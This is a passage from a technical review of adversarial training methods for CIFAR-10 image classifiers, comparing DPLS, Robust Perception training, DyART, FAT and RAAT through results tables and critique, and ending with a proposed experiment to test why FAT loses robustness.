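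Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of leaving hard images out of training. They measured difficulty by how often the model misclassified the unmodified image during training. They also tested label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and their own method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which moves more of it for harder images. They measured the robust scores with Adaptive Auto Attack, an alternative to AutoAttack.

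| Change to standard training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Remove the 10,000 easiest images | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Remove the 10,000 hardest images | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Smooth all labels equally | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training set raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.5. The model evidently learns something from these images that helps with unmodified photographs but not with attacked ones. DPLS avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy by keeping every image and lowering the target confidence for the hard ones. For example, if the hardest image has a target of 0.7 for its correct class, an image half as hard has a target of 0.85, and the nine other classes share the remaining 0.15. Smoothing all images equally, by the same average amount,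 had almost no benefit, so the benefit of DPLS comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images.

Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising them. Their network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when it was trained on them, but about 0% when they were left out. The low score is partly due to selection, since models tend to get these images wrong. In a better test, they replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones. Clean accuracy fell, but robust accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary adversarial training, so the correct labels on those images had apparently contributed very little to robustness.

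This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the attack on near-boundary images has little effect on robust accuracy. The two interventions affect clean accuracy differently because removing a hard image discards what the model could learn from its unmodified version, whereas weakening the attack preserves it. Together, the results favour keeping hard images in the training set but attacking them more weakly.

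### Has training already learned the failures too well?

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, go further and argue that standard adversarial training already trains the network too hard on the images it still misclassifies under attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the mean squared difference between its class scores for each original image and for the attacked version. When they tested an ordinary network with random noise, the scores changed more on the images it then misclassified than on those it still classified correctly. Training with random noise narrowed this gap. When they tested a network after standard adversarial training with PGD-20, the scores changed less on the misclassified images than on the others.

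They conclude that the network has already learned to respond consistently to these images, and that the boundary is in the wrong place. Training it to be more consistent would then teach it to ignore information that could help move the boundary. Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training, instead encourages the network's response to change smoothly as the perturbation grows. Robust Alignment has the same lead researcher and developed from the same idea.

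However, a simpler explanation for the measurement is that failures start near the decision boundary. Suppose the network scores one photograph 2.0 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", and another 8.0 and 2.0. A small change in the scores flips the first to "dog", while the second would remain "cat" after a much larger change. Failures would therefore show smaller changes even if the network had not learned them too well. The result does count against the assumption that failures must be images on which the network's response is unusually unstable, but it doesn't establish that training on them has gone too far.

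The practical benefit is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues list Robust Perception training at 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% under AutoAttack on a PreAct ResNet-18, which barely differs from ReBAT's results.

### Giving priority to small margins

Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, again gives near-boundary images priority, but differs from GAIRAT in what it trains on. Xu and colleagues had noticed that a training step can increase one image's margin while reducing another's. DyART tries to resolve such conflicts in favour of the smaller margins. For a correctly classified image with margin R, it adds the loss

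$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\exp(-\alpha R)\quad\text{if } R<\gamma,$$

and nothing if the margin is already at least γ. Misclassified images receive only ordinary training, so the method begins with a period of training on unmodified images to get most of them right.

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) compared DyART with an older method from Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates the margin by dividing the correct class's lead by the slope of that lead at the image. They added parts of DyART to the older method one at a time, using a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. For each version, the table shows the network that did best under APGD, the improved form of PGD.

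| Method | Clean accuracy | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues' method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training and DyART's loss, margin weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training and DyART's loss, margin weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Full DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

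Brooks and colleagues conclude that penalising small margins more heavily is very beneficial, but their results do not isolate that effect. Replacing the older loss with DyART's made little difference until they also raised the weight of the margin term from 25 to 1,000. The two changes together produced a large gain under APGD but almost none under AutoAttack.

The settings also prioritize vulnerable images only mildly. DyART's loss pushes on a margin R with strength exp(−αR), and Brooks and colleagues used α = 3 and a cut-off of γ = 16/255. If R is on the same scale as γ, the strength falls only from 1 for an image on the boundary to 0.83 for one whose margin has almost reached γ. The cut-off directs training towards vulnerable images more than the exponential does.

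Only full DyART produced real robustness. Brooks and colleagues suspect that it does better because it calculates more accurately how a change in the weights will change the margin. DyART locates a nearby boundary point and works out how the update will move it, much as MMA training does. The older method relies on an estimate of the slope at the original image, which can be badly wrong further away. Finding the margin more accurately did not help without also calculating this change more accurately.

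Brooks and colleagues did not run standard adversarial training on the VGG-16, so their results can't show whether prioritizing images with small margins works better than treating all images alike. They also omitted the weight averaging and ten million synthetic images that helped the original version of DyART reach its best results. The method does show that an image's weight and the strength of its attack can be chosen separately. GAIRAT gives a near-boundary image more weight and trains on the full attack, while DyART also prioritizes the image but trains on a point at the boundary.

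### How this may explain FAT's loss of robustness

FAT and RAAT both weaken the attack on vulnerable images, but FAT does so for many more of them. The table shows the largest change each method usually makes to an image, given the image's margin under the current model. The FAT values assume τ = 0 and steps of about 2/255, and the RAAT values leave out the regulariser.

| Image under the current model | Standard training | RAAT | FAT |
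|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 8/255 | 0.8/255 | None |
| Margin below 0.8/255 | 8/255 | 0.8/255 | Often one step, about 2/255 |
| Margin from 0.8/255 to 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | Stops at the first mistake |
| Margin above 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

The main difference is in the third row, which could contain a large share of the images. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 with standard training classified about 36 of every 100 test images correctly without an attack but incorrectly under AutoAttack. If the margins of those 36 images were spread evenly between 0 and 8/255, fewer than 4 images would have margins within a tenth of the budget, and more than 32 would have larger margins. The real distribution may be uneven, and training images tend to have larger margins than test images, but the group with larger margins is still likely to be much bigger.

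This may explain why FAT loses robustness under AutoAttack while RAAT does not. An image with a margin of 6/255 is close to withstanding the whole budget, and training on a full attack may increase its margin enough. FAT stops the attack near the boundary, so it increases the margin less. An image with a margin of 0.5/255 needs a much larger increase, so training on a full attack may reduce clean accuracy without making the image robust.

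This is an inference, and the Robust Alignment experiment supports it only indirectly. Wang and colleagues weakened the attack on images outside the near-boundary group, including images that the model classifies correctly under any attack within the budget, which FAT always attacks at full strength. They also cut the perturbation to 0.8/255 or zero, whereas FAT continues until the model makes a mistake. Their result therefore doesn't show how much robustness depends on the other images outside the group, which an attack within the budget can make the model misclassify.

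Researchers could test the explanation by applying early stopping only to images whose margin is below a chosen share of the budget, such as 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%. Every other correctly classified image would receive the full attack, and misclassified images would enter training unmodified in every run. At 100%, this would be the same as FAT with τ = 0. They would keep the network and training recipe fixed, repeat each setting several times, and measure clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy. For each threshold, a control run would apply early stopping to the same number of images, chosen at random from all those PGD can fool.

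If the explanation is right, clean accuracy should rise at the lowest thresholds while AutoAttack accuracy stays level. Robustness should fall only as the threshold approaches the full budget, and it should fall sooner in the random controls. If the controls did no worse than the runs that selected images by margin, the number of weakened attacks would matter more than which images received them, and FAT could keep its robustness by stopping early less often.
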